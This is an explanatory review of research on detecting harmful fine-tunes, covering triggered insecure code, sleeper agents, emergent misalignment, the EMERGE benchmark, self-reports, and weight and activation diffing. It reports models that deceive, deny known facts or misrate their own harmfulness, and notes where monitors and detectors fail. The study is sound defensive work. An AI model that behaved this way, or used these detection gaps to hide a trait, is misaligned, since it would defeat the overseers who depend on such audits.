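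A matched control trained on secure code helps to separate such accidents from the effect of a customer's data. Tan and colleagues reused an existing pair of insecure and secure datasets, then asked GPT-4o to rate the security of the code that the fine-tuned models wrote for 100 coding requests left out of the training data and for problems from two general coding benchmarks. The general problems are useful because the training requests were mostly for Python web applications, and a flaw might not carry over to other kinds of program.

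### The rate depends on the prompt

The code a model is given can determine whether the code it writes is secure. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests of programs that load stored data, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most programs used, while the JavaScript library was safe by default. Testing a fine-tuned model in Python and its parent in JavaScript would therefore mostly measure the difference between the libraries.

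Details unrelated to the programming task may also affect how often a model writes insecure code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, some of which named the kind of organisation that wanted the code, its location or both. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. The share of vulnerable answers was 19% without any added detail and 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

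CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3.7 points, so the rise is a little over two standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone could produce one or two rises that large. CrowdStrike also reports significant effects for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, which strengthens the evidence. But it gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

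Another possible weakness is the judge model that scored the answers. Its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human annotator's on 91% of 85 answers. Random errors would mostly shrink the effect. A bias would be worse, because code written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, and the judge might rate such code more harshly. Removing names from the code before scoring would test for this.

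CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. A refusal test made of harmful requests would miss these refusals too, because the Falun Gong requests were for ordinary software.

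Some changes of context have no effect. *SoK* (2025) tested whether models wrote more vulnerable code after seeing insecure examples in the prompt, and found no increase over a baseline of 45%. A checker therefore can't predict which details will matter, and should use the customer's system prompt in security tests as well as slant tests.

Context dependence can also be deliberate. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents" to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger.

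## Side effects of narrow training as warning signs

A checker who never tests a model's code, or tests it without the right trigger, might still notice a problem if the training had side effects on the model's other behaviour. The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to users who wanted to make money quickly. The researchers also trained two controls, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for flawed examples for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control became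 broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the change seems to depend on both the insecure code and what it implies about the assistant's intentions.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A checker who writes new questions will probably see a rate closer to 6%.

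Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on each kind of advice. They asked each copy 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

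### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Anyone who asked those models a few dozen open-ended questions would notice the problem, but a refusal test uses different prompts and may miss it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that shows which behaviours change. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours.

Refusing is a correct answer for four behaviours: dangerous content, abuse, help with weapons of mass destruction, and anti-human views. The other four are hallucination, deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For these, two judge models compare the answer with a reference, and a refusal doesn't count either way.

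A refusal test could detect at most half of what EMERGE measures. In practice it would detect less, because the anti-human items test whether the model agrees with claims, for example that AI should not have human oversight, and ordinary lists of harmful requests contain few items like these.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, which gave 104 fine-tunes. A model trained on bad medical advice isn't emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice, so they removed every test item on the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

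Δ = (r(fine-tuned) − r(parent)) / (1 − r(parent))

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If the parent model shows it in 20% of answers and the fine-tuned model in 60%, then Δ = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The overall shift is the average of Δ over the behaviours.

They also trained a control for every harmful fine-tune, in nearly all cases with the same prompts but harmless answers. The overall shift averaged 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the controls, so the harmful answers caused the change, not further training in itself. The one exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control dataset that doesn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts.

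The next table shows six of the eight models, averaged over the 13 harmful datasets. The last three columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Refusals, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | +27.3 | +58.1 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | +23.7 | +25.7 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +35.3 | +7.8 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +34.5 | +9.6 | +3.8 |
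| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +12.3 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Any refusal test would flag the typical Ministral fine-tune. The two Gemma-3 models are more worrying. They became far more likely to deny a fact they had been told was true, which is how the benchmark tests deception, yet they refused slightly more often than their parent models. Their dangerous content rose by 8 to 10 points, which is no more than harmless fine-tuning has caused in other studies.

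Deception is the behaviour that shifts most reliably, but the figures for it need some caution because the judge models score it poorly. When Domingues and colleagues checked their two judges against a human annotator, chance-corrected agreement on deception was only 0.44 for one and 0.36 for the other, with each estimate based on roughly 22 answers.

Most earlier studies measured a model's misalignment as a single rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. That rate tracks the overall shift well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but gives little information about which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, so a provider who ran only those questions would have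 concluded that the insecure-code models had no side effects.

The pattern across the eight behaviours probably could not identify very precisely what someone had trained into a model. After Domingues and colleagues removed the differences between datasets, a single factor explained 77.5% of the remaining variation, so the behaviours mostly rise and fall together. Deception and help with weapons are the most independent of the others.

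### Why the change is broad

The leading explanation is that the parent model already represents different kinds of speaker, including reckless and malicious ones, and that narrow harmful training makes it answer as one of them. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

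Nadaf did this separately in four unrelated domains, among them code and sports, and extracted the main directions of difference in each. The directions overlapped with a score of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The next step was to remove the shared directions from the activations h throughout a harmful fine-tune:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the directions, which are orthogonal and have length 1. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and 0.0% with the directions removed. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the unmodified parent model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

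This is strong evidence that the directions carry the broad misbehaviour, at least in this one model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the two can be separated. Nadaf's results on intentions are weaker. The same parent model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the code framed as teaching material. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order. The expected difference appeared only in the first training update, and it was small.

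Haseeb and Tahir's results also suggest that different harmful datasets change the same parts of a model. They ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how much each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three of the top five were the same for the medical, finance and sports models. Restoring the parent model's output at the finance model's top five heads cut its share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, although this test used only nine prompts.

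In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) address why training doesn't find a narrow solution, such as "give bad advice about money and nothing else". As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Follow the Gradient*, the broad solution fits the training data with a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text. Training moves towards whatever lowers the loss most easily, so the model learns to behave badly in general before it learns a rule about one subject.

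Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by changing the training schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and behaved better on other subjects. Reddy and colleagues provide different support by comparing the weight changes that individual training examples would cause. They found that examples of insecure code push a model in a direction similar to that of its later harmful answers. Using this similarity to distinguish insecure from secure examples worked 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

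By this argument, a checker can expect that someone who carelessly trains a model on harmful data will probably cause side effects. But training on harmful data doesn't always cause them. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, and it still behaved almost normally on alignment tests.

### Where the signal fades

Few real datasets consist entirely of harmful examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt resembled the coding data, the rates for the 90% mixture were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

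A misalignment rate of 0.4% is very hard to use as evidence. If a checker asks eight questions 100 times each, about three of the 800 answers would be misaligned. A judge model that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 would add about four false positives. Asking more questions helps only if the judge is accurate enough.

The same study retested the control trained on code framed as teaching material. The GPT-4.1 version was still almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts resembled its training data. The secure-code control stayed near zero in both conditions. The teaching-code control is therefore a poor example of a harmless model, at least for GPT-4.1; the GPT-4o rate was only 0.3% to 0.4%. Dubiński and colleagues also found that several methods of preventing emergent misalignment can produce models that behave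 well on standard questions but badly in contexts that resemble their training.

A provider can ask every standard question twice, once plainly and once in the format and subject matter of the customer's training examples. TruthfulQA scores can't replace this check, because they can stay unchanged in narrowly trained models. Someone who downloads the model without those examples has to guess the format from the model's declared purpose.

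The parent model also matters. Size doesn't predict the effect in EMERGE, where Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B are practically tied, but small models can still give a weak signal after training on some datasets. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. After training on insecure code, the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.21 and the medium-sized mini scored 0.56. After training on wrong trivia answers, nano scored 0.73.

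The two newest models in EMERGE shifted least. Qwen3.8-27B hardly shifted on any dataset, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual architecture kept their LoRA add-on from reaching most of the relevant layers. These results don't show that newer models are immune. Another team made the slightly older Qwen3.6-27B badly misaligned by training it on wrong answers to school mathematics at a learning rate of 0.00005. EMERGE used a rate of 0.00001 and one pass over the data, but the models and data differ too, so the learning rate may not be the reason.

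Scoring adds its own uncertainty. An answer usually counts as misaligned if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above about 50. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten different values on the alignment scale, so the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often it gave one particular score. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with 15 combinations of thresholds, and the ranking of the eight models never changed by more than one swap between neighbours. This is reassuring for comparing models, but a checker has to judge a single model, for which the absolute rate matters.

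Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to features of the data that have nothing to do with harm. Misaligned models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good data, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. A matched control should therefore have answers of the same length as those in the customer's data.

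### False facts with no harmful tone

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can cause emergent misalignment even when the answers are neither offensive nor dangerous. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For models trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most absurd. General capability barely fell.

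The second half of the study suggests that bad behaviour elsewhere is an unreliable sign of an implanted false belief, because models that had adopted the belief more fully tended to misbehave less. The researchers took 12 facts that the model knew, such as the result of the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the EU, and trained a separate model to state the opposite of each. They then used a probe on the activations to measure how strongly each model still represented the true version. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions.

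They also trained models on the same false claims presented within a coherent account of a world where the claims were true. These models represented the claims as true more fully, and on 11 of the 12 facts they were less misaligned. So a checker would see the fewest warning signs in a model that has fully absorbed a false claim and will apply it confidently in a dosing table or a news summary.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not try synthetic document fine-tuning or test claims about events the parent model had no view about, such as recent news. If conflict with prior knowledge causes the misbehaviour, such claims should cause little of it.

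A refusal test did no better at telling the false models from their truthful controls. The researchers ran StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, on models trained on two of the facts, and all the scores were near zero. The model that denied Brexit scored 0.042 and its control 0.020. The model that claimed Germany never legalised cannabis scored 0.018 and its control 0.038, so the false model looked safer. MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point of the parent model's. Only instruction-following got worse, falling five to eight points below the controls.

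Screening the data for harmful content would not have helped either. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, but at least 76% of those in datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice.

### Asking the model about itself

If training changes a model's general character, the easiest test might be to ask the model about it. Vaugrante and colleagues had their GPT-4.1 models rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful, and compared the ratings with the most harmful of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts. The parent models' answers scored about 0.07 for harmfulness, and these models rated themselves close to zero. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

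| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the repaired trivia models in the second row rated themselves almost harmless, while their harmfulness scores were still six times as high as those of their parent models. A model's self-rating therefore may not show whether a repair worked.

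Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some harmfully fine-tuned models still identify as aligned. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI and asked which fitted it better. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of 150 trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries to 65%, 97% and 92% of test questions, respectively.

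A 65% rate of at least one harmful answer in ten tries could come from a 10% chance on each try, if that chance were the same for every question (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%). A checker who asks each question only once could easily underestimate how harmful such a model is.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. Self-ratings were more informative than choices. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that always chose the aligned description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the parent. A checker should therefore ask for ratings in several formats and compare them with the parent's, rather than ask one yes-or-no question.

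Researchers have also trained models to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a LoRA adapter trained jointly on many fine-tuned models whose behaviours the researchers already knew. When the adapter is attached to a new model fine-tuned from the same parent, it makes that model describe in plain language what it has learned. The adapter outperformed earlier auditing tools on 56 models with hidden concerning behaviours.

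Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, then tested that add-on with seven other implanted behaviours. It missed some of them entirely, and in those cases it consistently reported behaviours the models did not have. Their own version gave some signal on all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the model's training dataset, which a provider would have and most people who download models would not. Even a provider should treat a report as a suggestion for what to test, because a fluent description of the wrong behaviour could misdirect the whole check.

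## Comparing a model's weights and activations with its parent

A model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong, but a checker who has the parent model can look for the change directly. Subtracting the parent's weights or activations from the fine-tuned model's leaves only what the training changed, so the checker doesn't have to guess a topic first. The result is hard to interpret because it is a very long list of unlabelled numbers.

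### Activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the topic of the training shows up even when the models read text that has nothing to do with it. They ran each fine-tuned model and its parent on 10,000 random samples of web text and recorded the middle layer's activations h for the first five tokens. At each position j they averaged the difference:

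δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(parent)]

The researchers then turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes the model name the concept a vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added a scaled copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerates what the training added. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started recommending high-growth stocks.

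To measure how useful this is, they gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and told it to work out the aim of the training. Other GPT-5 agents could only chat with the two models. A grader scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. The 33 fine-tuned models included 20 trained on synthetic documents containing false facts and six trained on harmful advice.

| Agent's evidence | Prompts it could send to both models | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or more) | Found most details (grade 4 or more) |
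|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar for a safety check. For a false fact, it required only the topic, such as cake baking, and a model fine-tuned on accurate baking advice would presumably produce the same words. All 33 models had something to find, so the experiment does not measure the false alarm rate. The topic is still useful, because a provider needs it to ask direct questions about a false belief and can also compare it with the customer's declared purpose.

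*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) also uses activations, but does try to separate harmful content from harmless. It passes the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and its parent's through a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features. It then discards the features that reflect writing style and measures the size of the rest. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this score flagged every fine-tune in which 1% of the training examples were harmful medical advice, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 2.5%. Tests of the model's output found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona gave no signal. However, the test prompts came from the same medical field as the training data, so the checker had to know roughly which subject to test.

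### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues doubt that their success rate would carry over to realistic models. Every document in their training sets concerns one topic, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that topic whatever the input. They tested this explanation by replacing the part of the activations that lies along δ with the parent's values. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, which suggests that the trace is a kind of overfitting.

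Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the trace fade quickly. With equal amounts of web text and the original training data, no agent averaged above grade 2. Broad chat training, the kind developers give a model before release, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained test models as stand-ins for models that picked up a problem during normal development.

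The warning applies less to fine-tuning providers, since many of their customers train on a single subject. But Slocum and colleagues implanted their false beliefs with an equal mix of documents and web pages, so activation differences would probably reveal much less about those models than one would expect from the 91%.

Part of the lost signal may be recoverable from a model's word scores. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute

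Δᵥ = ℓᵥ(fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(parent)

at many positions in ordinary text, and count which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. A token can gain a lot and still be too unlikely to turn up in an answer, so this catches changes that reading the answers would miss. Their method found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training text. On models with many implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

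In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the "too easy" claim. They built 61 models from two parents of about a billion parameters each, and gave each model one of three harmless quirks, such as steering talk about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools could identify a quirk still varied widely with the training method. Quirks acquired during a rerun of the parent's original preference training, which is closer to how a real problem might arise, were often among the hardest to identify.

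Their results on mixing disagree with Minder and colleagues'. They made eight comparisons using an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two comparisons, easier in two and no different in four. The two studies used different tools, which may explain some of the disagreement. A detection rate measured on test models trained one way is a poor predictor of the rate for models trained another way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference in a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, where those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations.

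### Weight differences

Let W be one of the parent's weight matrices and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple pieces:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to inputs that resemble v by adding a vector in the direction u, with strength σ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few should contain most of what the model learned. A LoRA add-on with r = 16 has at most 16 pieces.

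Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 strongest u directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model handles ordinary conversations, their monitor records how closely the activations align with each direction and keeps the highest and lowest values so far. A conversation that falls outside that range on any direction raises a flag. If n inputs have arrived in random order, the latest is the new highest or lowest on a given direction with probability 2/n, so with t directions

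false alarm rate ≤ about 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has t = 1,280, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The table gives the measured rates.

| What the training had done | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger, eight of nine set-ups | 93–100% | 0.2–0.7% |
| The ninth set-up | 67% | 0.2% |
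| Removed knowledge of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Removed hazardous biology and security knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Suppressed harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, and a rerun with other words did much better. All these figures are percentages of conversations, not of models. The monitor can catch a trigger the first time someone uses it, but it can't detect one before release, when nobody has sent it yet.

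Judging a whole model from its weights is a different task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first train reference models from the same parent, some on compliant answers to harmful requests and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. They average the weight changes in the harmful group (μ_C) and the harmless group (μ_N), then find the mixture that best matches an unknown model's change:

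W′ − W ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with score s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

The method, called TRACE, was compared with others on four parent models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Same kind of data as the references | Same harmful prompts, compliance or refusal | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
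|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest directions, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Parekh's activation score | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The second column is the most convincing because its harmless models are matched controls that were trained to refuse the same harmful prompts. TRACE still scored 0.995 against benign models when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan's method was built mainly to monitor conversations, so its low scores here don't show that it monitors them poorly. Parekh's score was designed for the same task as TRACE, but it did much worse here than in Parekh's own tests.

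TRACE detects only the kind of harm found in its reference models, though, so the user has to guess that kind in advance. On models with a trigger it scored 0.23, which is worse than chance, and adding references with the same trigger raised the score to 0.72. For models whose refusals have been removed entirely, the guess is easy, and four to eight reference models of each kind were enough.

A third use of the weight difference is to make a hidden behaviour more pronounced. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) does this by rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest direction of the change, and then questions the resulting model. On AuditBench this worked much better than earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline for models trained on example conversations. The second result matters more to a provider, because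 customers mostly upload example conversations. The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the gap between two models' word scores as the model writes, which brings out words that would normally be too unlikely to appear. It matched rank truncation without access to the weights.

### Tracing an edited fact

A ROME edit, such as the one about microchips in vaccines, adds a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix, W′ = W + abᵀ. Such an edit is easy to find with an exact copy of the parent, because subtracting the parent's weights leaves zero everywhere else. A compressed copy doesn't isolate the edit this way, because rounding changes nearly every weight.

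In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identify the object an edit inserted without using the parent model. They made 600 edits with known results, put each edited matrix into the model in turn, and trained the other weights in that layer to output the edited object from a fixed, meaningless input. For the vaccine edit, the object would be "microchips". On new edits, the model output the object without being given the question that the edit changed.

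To undo an edit, the method decomposes the edited matrix W′ itself, deletes up to 15 of its strongest components and keeps the rest. The edit tends to sit in the strongest components because it has to override what the matrix already stores.

| Model | Edited object recovered | Recovered, for kinds of fact not used in training | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
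| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

The often-quoted figures of 99% and 94% come from the oldest model in the table. The last column also reports the best number of deleted pieces for each model, chosen on the same facts. In Qwen, about a quarter of the edits survived deletion. A checker who recovers the object "microchips" still has to find out what contains them according to the edit.

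These figures cover one edited fact per model, inserted with ROME or a close variant. Other ways of implanting a falsehood make less concentrated changes. MEMIT, a related method, spreads its changes over several layers, and fine-tuning on thousands of documents changes many matrices at once, so no single matrix necessarily stands out. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes editing methods that store the new fact in an external memory, so examining the weights would not find it.

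Youssef and colleagues report that their approach extends to MEMIT and to batches of edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) undo chosen edits while keeping others, which matters if some were honest corrections. Their method works for a moderate number of edits, and someone must first specify which facts to reverse.

Methods for detecting whether a model has been edited at all are less developed. As Youssef and colleagues deleted pieces from a matrix, an edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of a random text, against 1.37 for the unedited model. The gap was smaller for Llama-3, at 1.84 against 1.36. The researchers don't give a threshold or an error rate for detecting edits.

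### Evidence for each objective

Most of this research targets triggers, false facts and harmful compliance, so coverage of the five objectives is uneven.

| Objective | Tried? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale refusal removal | Yes | Bao and colleagues' reference method separates harmful from harmless models almost perfectly; methods without harmful references do little better than guessing |
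| Single-category unlocking | No | The harmful references combine many categories |
| Implanted belief | Yes | Activation differences usually give the topic after narrow training, but few details; a single ROME edit is traceable even without the parent |
| Ideological slant | Barely | Weight directions showed political content in one public model |
| Vulnerable code | No | The harmful-advice models concerned medicine, sport and finance |

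The evidence on political slant comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe what activated each direction most. Six directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned politics, mainly Chinese political essays, and none did in OLMo or Llama. But political material made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's training data, so training a model on politics doesn't always produce a visible direction. A direction also shows the subject but not the side taken. Graham and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers would probably both be described as "economics". AuditBench includes models with political behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, but a model with a secret position differs from one that leans slightly to one side on every issue.

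This problem is worse for vulnerable code. Insecure and secure web code share a topic, so the words a checker recovers from a model trained on either would be about Python. Comparing the customer's model with a matched control trained on secure code, instead of with the parent, might remove the differences due to topic and isolate those due to the flaw, but none of these studies tested this.

### When the parent or the weights are missing

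Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name the model they were built from, and without that model the differences in weights and activations can't be computed. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when the tools had a reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, their monitor worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.

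An imperfect reference can sometimes replace the parent. Minder and colleagues used the version from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as with the parent on five false facts in two model families. A person who can identify only the family of a downloaded model may therefore still learn what topic it was fine-tuned on, at least if the training was narrow. Adversarial decoding can also use a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

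*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour. The behaviour becomes more prominent in models that already had it than in those that did not. Training too many parameters removes this difference, and the checker has to specify the behaviour before training.

If a service returns only text, the checker can't see the weights, the activations or, usually, the full word scores that Kocher and colleagues' method needs, and can only compare the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model comparing two models' outputs does about as well as a method based on internal features. But comparing answers can show only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes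 agents that found real differences between a test model and its parent but missed the secret behaviour, a failure that the post attributes to the test model. In the auditing game of *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the teams examining language models needed hints about the harmful behaviour before their methods worked.

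## Auditing agents that see the training data

The teams in that auditing game needed a hint about what to look for, and a fine-tuning provider already has one in the customer's dataset. A person would need days to read thousands of examples and test the model for whatever they suggest, so Egler and colleagues gave the job to an agent, a language model that picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

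### How the fine-tuning auditor works

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no extra training. It investigates for as many turns as it needs and ends with a risk score from 0 to 10. It can use six tools:

- view a single training example
- get a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model reads every example in batches of 100
- send the same prompt to the fine-tuned model and its parent
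- run the HEx-PHI refusal benchmark and get the share of harmful answers
- run HEx-PHI with altered prompts, for example with a system prompt copied from the training data
- run Python code

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned OpenAI models. Five of the eight harmful ones comply with harmful requests, in most cases only when the prompt has a particular form. Two were trained on insecure code, one of them with a trigger, and the last acquired its misbehaviour by training on another misaligned model's output. The five harmless models were trained on two general assistant datasets, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

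Filtering the data would not have separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, one of the two harmless assistant datasets.

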